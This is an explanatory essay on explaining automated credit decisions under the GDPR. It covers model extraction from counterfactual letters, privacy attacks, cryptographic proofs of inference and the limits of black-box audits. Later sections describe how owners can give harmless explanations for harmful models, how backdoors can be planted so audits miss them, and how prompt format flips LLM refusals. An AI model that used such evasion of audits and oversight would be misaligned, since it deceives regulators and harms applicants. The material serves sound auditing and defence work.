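Defenders of counterfactuals, including Wachter and colleagues, reasonably reply that even a limited explanation can expose a mistake in someone's file. But whether it does depends on which counterfactual the person gets. Suppose an applicant earns €40,000 and has missed one payment, but her file wrongly shows two. Under the original rule she scores 8 − 6 = 2, and the lender refuses her. She has no reason to suspect a mistake if the lender tells her that €55,000 would have been enough, but she will see the error if it tells her that one missed payment instead of two would have been enough. Huang and Grote convincingly conclude that showing people their data and asking them to check it is a much better way to find errors. A lender that already lists the data it used would only have to add the values.

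The counterfactual then has a different purpose, to show that the error mattered. Once the applicant has proved that she missed only one payment, the lender can run the corrected file and get a score of 5. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this enough to reverse the decision, because the lender could resist only by doubting its own model. They want people to have limited "what-if" access to run such tests themselves, and say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to it.

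How the lender handles the complaint also matters. Wachter and colleagues noted that the GDPR leaves open whether a person must make the new decision or the lender can run the model again. A second run is enough to resolve the complaint about the missed payment. But for the applicant with €42,000 whose postcode counts against her, the model would subtract the same point and refuse her again.

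## How much of the model the explanations give away

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because telling an applicant that an income of €40,000 would have secured the loan seems to keep the lender's formula secret. A single explanation usually does, but a lender sends one to everyone it refuses, and somebody who collects enough of them may be able to rebuild the model, which researchers call model extraction. When Wang, Qian and Miao reviewed the question in *DualCF* (2022), some researchers still held that counterfactuals expose too little to matter, but most experiments since then have contradicted them.

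A counterfactual helps a copier more than a plain decision does because it lies on or near the decision boundary. If the lender refuses someone with an income of €30,000, the copier learns only that the required income is higher, and it could be €31,000 or €300,000. With black-box access, the copier could find the figure over several queries, but the letter saying that €40,000 would have been enough reveals it immediately.

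### Copying the loan rule from two letters

Suppose the lender refuses two people. One earns €30,000, has missed one payment, and learns that €40,000 would have been enough. The other earns €20,000, has missed none, and learns that €25,000 would have been enough. If they compare letters and know that the model is linear, meaning that it adds up points in fixed proportions, they can draw a straight line through the two boundary points. One missed payment raises the required income from €25,000 to €40,000, so:

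Required income = €25,000 + €15,000 × missed payments

This formula reproduces every approval and refusal the lender makes under the rule. The two applicants still can't tell that the lender uses the numbers 2, 3 and 5, since 4, 6 and 10 would lead to the same decisions. They therefore can't calculate anyone's score, which matters if the lender also uses scores to set interest rates.

Real models have more features, but the number of letters needed grows slowly. Otto and colleagues show that *p* boundary points are enough for a linear model with *p* features, as long as no point is a combination of the others. Someone with 20 sufficiently varied letters and the recipients' data could work out the approval rule of a lender that uses 20 features. German law helps with the first step, since § 37a entitles each person to a list of the data and criteria behind her score.

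Applicants, as well as rivals, may have reason to copy a model. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that applicants could pool the explanations in their letters to estimate their chances before they apply, which is useful when a formal application for a credit card lowers a person's credit score.

### When one counterfactual is enough

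Both letters changed only the income. Suppose the lender's program instead looks for the nearest approved point by ordinary straight-line distance, counting €10,000 and one missed payment as one unit each. For the applicant at (3, 1), it finds roughly (3.31, 0.54). Income is 0.31 higher and missed payments are 0.46 lower, so the changes are in the ratio 2 to −3, the same as the weights in the lender's rule. The copier can then put the new point into the formula to get the pass mark, 2 × 3.31 − 3 × 0.54 = 5.

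The closest counterfactual is the point where a circle growing around the applicant first touches the boundary. The circle and the boundary run in the same direction there, so the line from the applicant to the counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle. For a linear model, the weights point along that line. Otto and colleagues proved that one such counterfactual reveals the whole boundary of a linear model, however many features it has. Dissanayake and Dutta proved that the right angle also holds for smooth curved boundaries, where each counterfactual reveals the boundary's direction at one point.

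A lender can easily avoid this leak. It can report missed payments as whole numbers, and it can use the distance function that Wachter and colleagues preferred, which tends to change a single feature and so hides the other weights. But if the copier can choose the inputs, Otto and colleagues' method for such distances still needs only *p* + 1 counterfactuals in nearly all cases, where *p* is the number of features. For a model with 20 features, that is 21 counterfactuals.

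### Copying more complex models

Someone can copy a neural network by sending it data on real or invented people, collecting the decisions and counterfactuals, and training a new model on them. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to test this. They copied small networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit card default. The copies gave the same answer as the originals in about 90% or more of test cases with 250 queries, and in 93% to 98% with 1,000. Knowing the original's architecture made little difference.

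Wang and colleagues identified a weakness in this method. Suppose the lender refuses someone with €10,000 and one missed payment and replies that €40,000 would have been enough. A training program that treats these as ordinary examples will tend to put the boundary about halfway between them, near €25,000. To correct this, Wang and colleagues send the counterfactual back and ask for its own counterfactual, which might be €39,900. The two counterfactuals lie close to the boundary on opposite sides. With few queries, this gave the best agreement on all five of their datasets.

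A lender has no reason to tell approved applicants how they could have been refused, so Dissanayake and Dutta used only the counterfactuals for refusals. They instead trained the copy to treat each counterfactual as a point near the boundary rather than as a typical approval. With 400 queries, agreement reached 94% to 99% on four datasets, compared with 89% to 92% for the 2020 method. The table gives results from both papers for Adult Income, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, though the two papers copied different networks.

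| What the copier used | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only (Aïvodji and colleagues) | 8,059 | 81% |
| Decisions and counterfactuals (Aïvodji and colleagues) | 250 | 92% |
| The same | 1,000 | 94–95% |
| The same, without knowing what realistic data look like | 1,000 | 84–86% |
| Counterfactuals for refusals only, 2020 method (Dissanayake and Dutta) | 400 | 91% |
| Counterfactuals for refusals only, new method (Dissanayake and Dutta) | 400 | 94% |

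The first row probably makes counterfactuals look more powerful than they are. That copy predicted people's true income class correctly 76% of the time, about as often as if it had predicted a low income for everyone, so it seems to have learned very little from 8,059 answers. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between methods shrank as the number of queries grew. Counterfactuals mainly reduce the number of queries needed, so someone willing to send more could copy the model without them.

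Models with many features can be much harder to copy closely. Dissanayake and Dutta analyzed copies whose boundaries are made of flat pieces. They proved that if the original model's boundary curves smoothly around the approved region, the disagreement between copy and original shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/(*d*−1)), where *n* is the number of counterfactuals and *d* is the number of features. With 3 features, doubling the number of counterfactuals halves the disagreement. With 21 features, halving it takes 1,024 times as many. In their simulations, however, the disagreement shrank faster than the formula predicts.

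Counterfactuals can let an attacker make an exact copy of a model built from decision trees. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, first request the counterfactual nearest to the middle of the input space. The value at which it differs from the middle is one of the model's thresholds, so they divide the space there and repeat the request in each part. When a part contains no counterfactual, the model gives the same answer everywhere in it. The copy provably matches the original on every input. However, a model with ten thresholds in each of five features can have 11⁵ = 161,051 parts, and in the worst case the attacker must search them all. The attack also requires a service that always finds the nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker chooses, and no lender offers this by letter.

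Other kinds of explanation can also give the model away. According to *SoK*, one query for a linear model's gradient reveals all its weights. For a small image network, 10 gradient queries produced a copy as accurate as one made from 1,000 ordinary predictions.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to round the figures. Suppose the lender rounds every required income up to the next €10,000. The applicant with no missed payments is now told €30,000 instead of €25,000, and the one with a single missed payment is still told €40,000. From these two figures, a copier who knows about the rounding can conclude only that a missed payment raises the required income by less than €20,000. But letters to people with two, three and four missed payments would give €60,000, €70,000 and €90,000, and from all five letters the copier could work out that the increase is between €13,333 and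 €16,667. Rounding therefore delays the copier but doesn't stop them. It may also lead the first applicant to wait for a pay rise of €10,000 when €5,000 would have been enough.

A range protects the secret even less if its lower end is the exact boundary. "Between €40,000 and €55,000" gives someone copying the model the same boundary point as "€40,000".

The lender could also add the safety margin that makes its advice more reliable. Otto and colleagues found that a margin doubles the number of queries needed to copy a linear model if the copier knows the margin's size. Wang and colleagues tested neural networks with counterfactuals required to reach a confidence of 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and the copies were almost equally good at each level. Networks tend to become very confident within a short distance of the decision boundary, so even a counterfactual with 90% confidence lies close to it.

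Online services can limit the number of requests per customer and watch for suspicious patterns. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that these measures would stop their attack, because the attacker needs few queries, can send them all at once, and can spread them over many accounts. False accounts are harder to create at a bank that checks identities. But the bank must still explain its decision to each person entitled to an explanation, so it can restrict hypothetical queries far more easily than the letters that explain its decisions.

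Adding random noise to the counterfactuals works better against copying. *SoK* reports an experiment with differential privacy, which adds just enough randomness to hide the influence of any single record. Copies made from these counterfactuals were little better than copies made without any, and the explanations kept some of their usefulness. But a noisy figure can mislead applicants. If the lender writes €38,000 instead of €40,000, an applicant may follow the advice and be refused again. The lender can run each figure through the model first and discard the ones that fail, but this removes some of the noise. A copier can also average out most of the noise. If each figure is off by about €3,000 at random, the average over 100 similar applicants is off by only about €300.

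Private retrieval protects the applicant rather than the lender. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which at least two servers hold copies of the records of accepted people. The applicant mixes random numbers into her data before sending it, so neither server can read it. Each server compares what it received with every record, and she combines the answers so that the random numbers cancel out. She then retrieves the accepted record closest to her own. If the servers do not share what they receive, the lender never learns who she is or what she asked, so it also could not recognise someone copying the model. In the basic version, she also learns how far she is from every accepted person in the database, though later versions leak less.

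### Exposing people in the training data

A lender may accept the risk of copying for the sake of its customers, but the people whose records trained the model have no say in that decision. The main danger to them is that someone can find out whether a particular person's record was used. For a loan model, this might reveal only that the person once borrowed from the bank, but for a model trained on patients with one disease, it would reveal a diagnosis.

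*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) introduced an attack that uses the distance between a person's data and her counterfactual to infer whether she was in the training data. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) gives the intuition that training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, so people in the training data tend to be further from it than similar people who are not. The attacker, who must already know the person's record, trains several stand-in models without it, measures how far away her counterfactual is in each, and checks whether the real model's counterfactual is unusually distant.

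*SoK* reports that the attack correctly flagged 5.13% of the people in the training data for a set of home loan records, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Given 1,000 people from each group, it would flag about 51 correctly and 10 wrongly, so roughly five in six of those flagged would have been in the training data. In several tests on other datasets, the attack did little better than guessing.

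These attacks need access to the model, so a company might stop them by limiting queries. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, carried out successful attacks without that access, using only a collection of counterfactuals issued to different users. They treated the collection like synthetic data, the artificial records that organisations release in place of real ones. If the counterfactuals cluster more tightly around a person's record than expected from the general population, that person was probably in the training data.

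Some programs build counterfactuals out of real records. One of the methods Babaei and colleagues tested replaces the applicant's values one by one with those of the most similar person who got the other result. Another returns a training record. This guarantees a realistic counterfactual but gives the applicant another customer's data, and if she recognises the person from a few details, she learns everything else in the record.

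One remedy is to release a counterfactual only if at least *k* people match it. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports that even *k* = 2 made many of the explanations invalid, and that one type of attack still often succeeded. Training the model with differential privacy gives the people in the data a formal privacy guarantee, but according to *SoK*, it can shift the decision boundary and make the advice harder to follow. It also doesn't protect the model itself, which a copier can extract like any other. A lender's easiest precaution is probably to search for counterfactuals using invented values instead of real records, and to report only the values that change.

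Explanations can also expose the person who receives them. If the loan applicant posts a SHAP report online showing that she lost 2 points for income compared with someone earning €40,000, anyone who knows the rule can work out that she earns €30,000. *SoK* describes such attacks on commercial services, and they work whether or not the person was in the training data.

### What a court should make of a secrecy claim

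Based on the research on copying, an authority or court weighing a company's secrecy claim could ask how many of the company's existing explanations someone would need to rebuild the model. If 20 ordinary letters are enough, disclosing the weights would reveal little more, and the claim should count for little. The claim is much stronger if a copier would need thousands of specially chosen queries. The company can find out by running the published attacks on its own model, and the court could ask for the results.

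The easiest models to copy are common in lending. Otto and colleagues note that banking rules often restrict nonlinear models and favour ones that people can interpret. But a lender's scorecard may be harder to copy than the loan rule. If it gives the same points to every income between €30,000 and €40,000, for example, a letter shows that an income in the next interval would have been enough, but not how many points that interval adds. The court would need to know which kind of model it is dealing with.

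A company does not necessarily lose its trade secret when its explanations reveal enough to rebuild the rule. A rule that someone could piece together from letters held privately by 20 people is not yet generally known, and a court is unlikely to find that a company failed to protect its secret by obeying a legal duty to explain. The EU directive on trade secrets also lets people acquire a secret by studying or testing a publicly available product. It is unclear whether a credit decision counts as such a product, and so whether a rival could lawfully work out the rule from letters.

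The court should also ask which information the company wants to keep secret. The two loan letters revealed who gets a loan, but not the scores, the past loans used to set the weights, or the lender's reasons for choosing those weights. A company could reasonably ask to keep its training data confidential even if its approval rule is already largely known.

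## Checking that the explanation matches the decision actually made

An explanation is of little use if it describes a different calculation from the one that produced the decision. Something like this seems to have happened to CK. Dun & Bradstreet showed her a very good score, supposedly based on an equal weighting of her data, but the phone company had refused her because of a bad one. The same calculation on the same data could not have produced both scores.

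Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained the score properly. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna refused CK's request to enforce it. The city thought the agency had told her enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK took the city to the Vienna court, which asked whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the person can find out whether it is accurate. Otherwise, the court reasoned, any controller could give out incorrect information and the right to that information would be useless.

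The Court of Justice of the European Union said that if the agency had never given CK the profile it produced for the phone company, she could get it through her ordinary right of access to her data. If that profile differed from the result she had been shown, the agency also had to explain how it produced the profile. The judges did not say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. Since they let an agency show its alleged secrets only to the data protection authority or a court, those bodies will probably do most of the checking. The GDPR entitles the authority to all the information it needs for its tasks.

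Owners can also have a motive to mislead. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that prefers an explanation nobody can contest, because an applicant could use the true one to prove discrimination in court. Researchers have shown that an owner can make explanations based only on a model's outputs look harmless even when the decision rule is harmful. Secrecy makes this easier, since outsiders can't see whether the owner uses one model for decisions and another for explanations.

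### Checks on a single decision

Suppose the lender with the 1-point postcode penalty uses the original rule, without the penalty, to write its letters and answer auditors. The applicant with €30,000 and one missed payment who lives in the penalised postcode scores 2 under the real rule and 3 under the original one, so both refuse her. The lender tells her in its letter that €40,000 would have been enough, which is false because with the penalty she would have scored only 4.

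A checker can start by rerunning the decision on the data the lender lists. Here the system returns "refused", which agrees with the letter. This proves only that the system the checker queried refuses someone with these data, and a coin toss would have agreed with the letter half the time. The system that made the original decision may also have used data that the lender did not list. Comparing scores is a much stricter test. If the lender kept the score from the original decision, the checker would see that it was 2, while the rerun gives 3. The same comparison would have exposed the problem in CK's case.

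A rerun proves less when a language model made the decision. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the rounded arithmetic these models normally use gives slightly different results depending on the software, how many requests are processed together and the order in which numbers are added. One changed word can then alter everything after it. A single mismatch is therefore not evidence of deception, and the checker again needs many runs.

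The checker can also submit the counterfactual. The system approves an income of €40,000 with one missed payment, as the letter promised. If the letter also claims that no lower income would have worked, the checker can try €39,900, which the system should refuse. If either result contradicts the letter, that proves the letter does not describe the system being queried. In this example both results match the letter, but the letter is still wrong because the applicant was refused by a different system, which it does not describe correctly.

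### Comparing customers

Letters to similar people should agree. Under the original rule, everyone with one missed payment needs €40,000, so a letter that gives €45,000 would show that something else affects the decision. But this lender writes every letter with the same harmless rule, so the letters all agree even though some are false.

An auditor learns more by comparing explanations with other people's decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many customers the auditor needs data on to do this. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule plus the region where it is supposed to hold, such as "the lender refuses anyone who earns less than €50,000 and has missed at least two payments". An explanation fails if the share of decisions in its region that contradict the rule is above a tolerance the auditor has set. The auditor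 then estimates what share of all customers received explanations that fail.

To do this, the auditor needs several customers in each region. Suppose a region covers the middle half of customers on each of 20 unrelated features. It contains (1/2)²⁰ of them, or about one in a million, so finding 20 people inside it would take the records of about 20 million customers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the auditor needs more data as the regions get smaller. They concluded that groups of users, even when a campaigning organisation coordinates them, cannot check explanations this way for typical models with many features. The check is feasible when regions are reasonably large, so a consumer group could still test the rule about income and missed payments. A bare counterfactual is harder to check because it describes only two points and no region.

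Explanations that pass the check fit the decisions in the sample, but they may still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore call passing necessary but not sufficient for trust, and think auditors of complex models need more access. Yadav and colleagues object that such checks put the whole burden of proof on customers, when no single customer ever sees enough explanations to run them.

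An auditor who can choose the queries is in a better position. *XAudit* (2022) finds counterfactuals "extremely helpful" in theory for testing how sensitive a linear model is to a particular feature. This fits the finding that one counterfactual can reveal a linear model's whole decision boundary. But counterfactuals only help the auditor if the owner answers the queries with the model it actually uses.

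The checker can test whether the audit system decides as the real one does by comparing its answers with decisions that real customers received. The checker should get the decision letters from the customers, since a lender could leave out any that don't match. In the example, the two rules disagree only about people in the postcode who would pass the original rule by less than a point. If these people make up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 300 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If they make up 0.1%, the checker needs about 3,000 decisions for the same chance.

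If all 300 sampled decisions match, the checker can be fairly confident that the two systems differ for no more than about 1% of applicants. For a lender with a million applicants a year, that could still be 10,000 people. The sample may also miss behaviour that depends on a rare input.

The expert in Vienna asked for a year's worth of other people's scores for a related check. The Vienna court suggested that the agency could show these scores only to the authority or a court, which would do the comparison for CK.

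### Fixing the model version

All these checks can go wrong if the lender has changed its model since the decision. A regulator could require the lender to keep every version and to log the version, data, score and time of each decision. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, describes proving which version is running as technically tractable. It adds that this would show an auditor or user whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated.

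If the lender logs which model version made each decision, a checker can rerun the decision on that version. Such a log would also show whether different models explain the widely differing scores that SCHUFA gave one man for the same bank. But the lender writes the log and could record version 7 after using version 8. Depositing a copy of version 7 with the regulator would stop the lender from altering it later, but would not prove that version 7 made the decision.

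### Committing to a model and proving its answers

Cryptographers can close this gap without showing the model to anyone. The method has three steps:

1. The lender feeds the model's weights and a secret random number into a public function, which returns a short string called a commitment. The lender publishes the string.
2. For each application, the lender calculates the decision and the explanation, and its software produces a proof that both came from the committed weights.
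3. The applicant's software, or an adviser's, checks the proof against the published string, her data and the answer. It does not need the weights.

A commitment is binding, which means the lender cannot feasibly find other weights that fit the same string. It is also hiding, so nobody can work out the weights from the string. The random number is essential for a model as small as the loan rule. Without it, a rival could feed every plausible set of three numbers into the public function until one produced the same string.

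The proof in the second step is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Roughly, the lender's software breaks the calculation into a long list of small equations and commits to every intermediate value. Random numbers that the lender cannot choose are then used to combine the equations into a few tests. If even one equation is false, the tests will almost certainly fail. Extra randomness hides the values from the checker.

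The published string has to be the same for everyone. If a lender could give each applicant a different string, it could use a different model for each of them and still give a valid proof for every answer.

### Proofs of explanations

Yadav and colleagues built what they believe is the first system for proving explanations of a confidential model. It uses LIME, which fits a formula to the model's outputs at random points near the applicant's data. A lender might pick points that suit it, so the lender and the applicant each supply a random number, and the sum determines the points. The proof covers the choice of points, the model's output at each one, and the fit of the formula. Fitting the formula inside the proof would be slow, so the proof only establishes that the formula is close to the best possible fit.

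The tests used income and credit data, with small neural networks of two 16-unit layers and forests of five or six decision trees. With 300 random points, proving a network's explanation took up to 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking the proof took 0.12 seconds. Another version took 4.85 minutes because it first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes, in effect a counterfactual, and fits the formula there. Many lenders' scoring models are no bigger than these networks, and a five-minute delay is acceptable when sending a refusal letter.

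Counterfactuals should take less computation to prove than LIME explanations. The lender has to prove two model outputs, one for the real data and one for the changed data, instead of the 300 for LIME. Proving that no smaller change would have worked would be much harder.

The system keeps the weights secret but assumes that the model's architecture is public. For the loan rule, outsiders would learn that the score is a weighted sum of income and missed payments. The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the decisions and explanations already reveal, but someone could still use the decisions and explanations in a collection of letters to copy the model.

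### Proofs for language models

Until recently, proofs for large language models were too slow to use. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still called such proofs infeasible for large models.

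By November, proofs that a particular model produced a response had become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for producing these proofs, which Anthropic tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve averages about nine seconds.

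The table compares this with two other systems. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one run | 2.4 s | Yes |
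| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 s per 1,000 tokens, on average | About 17 s | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | No |

FlashProve still needs about 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. That would be expensive for a chatbot, but a lender makes far fewer decisions and each one matters more. Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, formally verified protocol and running code match, so a regulator would want an independent review of the checking program.

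The systems also differ in what they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token, according to Solberg. This could be enough for a model that answers "approved" or "refused", provided the lender always takes the most likely answer, but it would not cover a whole letter. Solberg's Sable proves the entire reply, including any random choices, but its proofs leak enough information that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. A lender with a secret model could send such proofs to an authority but not to applicants.

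Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because exact proofs can't handle ordinary rounded arithmetic. Solberg's version picks the same next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. If the lender makes its decisions with the original, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one that made the decision. The lender can avoid this by making its decisions with the whole-number version. A scorecard that adds up whole points doesn't have this problem, because it already uses only whole numbers.

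*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes committing to the model as the provider actually runs it and proving randomly chosen parts of each calculation. The commitment also covers hidden prompts and settings. This matters for lending because a lender could add a postcode penalty to a language model's instructions without changing any weights.

However, Song's method has to tolerate some errors. At the default setting, a response can pass even if just under half of its tokens break the committed rule for choosing them. That may be acceptable for catching a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for a loan decision, which can depend on one word. The tolerance can be lowered from 50% to 10%, but each proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

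### Valid proofs of bad decisions

If Dun & Bradstreet had published a commitment, CK could have checked whether the score she saw and the score the phone company received came from the same rule. She still would not have learned whether it was reasonable to rate her as unable to pay €10 a month. A proof shows that the owner used the committed model, not that the model's reasons are good, so a lender that commits to the rule with the postcode penalty can attach a valid proof to every refusal.

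The proof also does not check whether the applicant's data is correct. If her file wrongly shows two missed payments, the lender can prove that its model refuses someone with two missed payments, but she has to find the error herself.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot protect people from an owner that has trained the committed model to give biased decisions with innocuous explanations. They think preventing this would require a proof of how the owner trained the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a method for such proofs. On a 512-token test, proving took 16 to 131 seconds for models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. But proving that an owner followed its stated training procedure does not show that the procedure or the data were sound.

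An owner can also prove that its secret model passed an audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, by Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), describes an insurer that proves its claims model is accurate on an auditor's test cases, then proves that each customer's decision came from the same model. They found that a certified pass may not hold for new customers if the owner already knows the test data. In one experiment, accuracy fell from over 99% to under 30%. The auditor should therefore use fresh test cases that are independent of both the model and its training data.

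## What testing by queries alone can miss

A regulator that has checked one refusal letter knows very little about how the lender's system treats other applicants. To find out, it has to audit the whole system. Casper and colleagues make five claims against relying on black-box access alone for such an audit. Some follow from logic, while others depend on evidence about particular systems and methods.

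### Five claims against black-box audits

The main argument against relying on queries alone is that there are too many possible inputs to test. A form with 20 questions and 10 possible answers to each allows 10²⁰ different applications, and an auditor who submitted a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Casper and colleagues conclude that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can establish a guarantee about a black-box system. This follows logically, since two systems can agree on every input the auditor tried and differ on the next one. But assumptions can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. An auditor who knows that a lender's rule adds up points in fixed proportions can work out the whole approval rule from a few well-chosen queries, as could someone trying to copy it.

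Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot turns down a dangerous request, a tester can't tell whether the language model refused or a separate filter blocked the request, which matters if the company later changes the filter. How much this matters depends on the system, and an owner could largely solve the problem by letting the auditor query each part on its own.

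The results of an audit depend on which inputs the auditor chooses. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that small changes in the format of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. An auditor who tried only one format of each request could pass a model that an auditor using another format would fail.

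Evidence also supports the claim that black-box explanations are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues cite research in which black-box explanation methods, including some for counterfactuals, failed to identify which inputs caused an output. But the claim is too broad for counterfactuals, since one query can confirm the sentence about €40,000.

Finally, black-box audits give developers little help with repairs. An auditor can hand over the inputs that caused a failure, and the developer can train the model on them, but this may leave the underlying fault in place or create new ones. As evidence, Casper and colleagues cite language models whose safety training was almost entirely undone by further training on a few harmful examples. Better training methods could weaken this claim. The limitation also matters less to a regulator deciding whether a lender may use a system than to the developer,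 which has inside access anyway.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

How much a finite number of queries can miss is easy to calculate. If a fraction *p* of test inputs triggers some behaviour, one random query misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that one input in a million triggers:

| Queries | Chance that all of them miss it |
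|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 5% |
| 4.6 million | 1% |

According to Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, an auditor needs about ln(1/η)/*p* queries to keep the chance of missing a behaviour below η, where *p* is the chance that a single query reveals it. A 95% chance of finding the behaviour therefore requires about 3/*p* queries.

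Even then, the auditor has to recognise the behaviour. Approval of an application that the lender should have refused looks like any other approval, so the auditor must also know the right answer for each test application.

Auditors can often do better than random queries by guessing where faults are likely, for instance among applicants close to the pass mark. Srivastava proved that this doesn't help in the worst case. If the inputs that trigger a fault are scattered without a pattern, earlier answers don't improve the small chance that the next query hits one. Accidental faults usually do have a pattern, so the worst case is probably too pessimistic for them.

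### Why a deliberate trigger is worse

A fault that randomly affects one application in a million will cause about one bad decision a year at a lender that receives a million applications a year, so an auditor who misses it overlooks little harm. If 3 million realistic test applications produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the real failure rate is below about one in a million.

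This reasoning fails for a backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately placed in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A person who knows the trigger can use it in every application, so we can't estimate how often the behaviour will appear in real use from how often it appears in tests. Tests can also differ from real use by accident, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car that was tested in very little snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

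Srivastava also calculated how badly this can distort an audit. Let *p* be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, *q* the share of real inputs that do, and *L* the extra harm the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who tries to estimate the real level of harm from *n* random tests will be wrong by an average of at least

(*qL*/4)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

for either a safe model or one with the trigger. Suppose the trigger is in one test input in a million but in 10% of real ones, and always causes a failure. After 100,000 tests, the average error is at least 0.1/4 × 0.90, or about 2.3 percentage points. No cleverer analysis of the same results can reduce it further.

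Someone who plants a trigger in a model can make it as rare as they like. If the trigger is one exact combination of 40 yes-or-no details, three million random queries have about one chance in 370,000 of hitting it.

### Backdoors that inside access may not reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even looking inside a model may not be enough to detect a backdoor. In their hypothetical example, a bank hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it, and it sells this service to applicants.

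"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a company could add a backdoor to any model it trains, and that nobody limited to queries could feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. For certain training methods, it also proves that the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems would take too long to solve in practice.

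Casper and colleagues are right that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, but the stronger result shows that reading the weights may not reveal them either. The proof covers only a few fairly simple kinds of model, such as networks with a single hidden layer. It shows what a skilled attacker could do to them, so inspectors may still catch cruder backdoors.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to protect a model without detecting the backdoor. The bank could require proof that the company trained the model correctly and chose its random numbers honestly. They think this could work when the company supplies only computing power, but is much harder when the bank also depends on the company's expertise. The bank could also add random noise to each application before the model sees it, which disrupts small alterations as long as the bank knows roughly how large they can be.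 Training the model a little further is less promising, because some of these backdoors survive it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers have less power if they can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. A training process that teaches the model to recognise a trigger is itself a way of learning the trigger from examples. An inspector who knows the process and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat it to get a working detector, so the attacker can't teach the model a trigger that such an inspector couldn't learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the inspector couldn't reconstruct.

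The inspector still needs examples of the trigger, and random queries will almost never produce one. Kaneko expects the examples to come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident. The result is therefore more useful to a bank that has already caught some fraudulent applications than to a regulator doing a routine audit. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger, not finding out whether a model has a backdoor.

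### Models that are right for the wrong reason

A model can also pass its tests through a spurious mechanism, meaning it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its data but is not a sound reason for it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that based its decisions on the type of scanner. Another network identified wolves by the snow in the background.

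Ordinary test data may not expose such a model. If the test images come from the same hospital as the training images, the scanner predicts the right answer in both, and the model scores well. Finding the fault doesn't necessarily require inside access, but somebody has to think of checking for it. Researchers discovered the reliance on snow with LIME, which uses only a model's outputs. Better test data could expose the reliance on the scanner. If every test image came from the same scanner, a model that relied entirely on the scanner could only guess.

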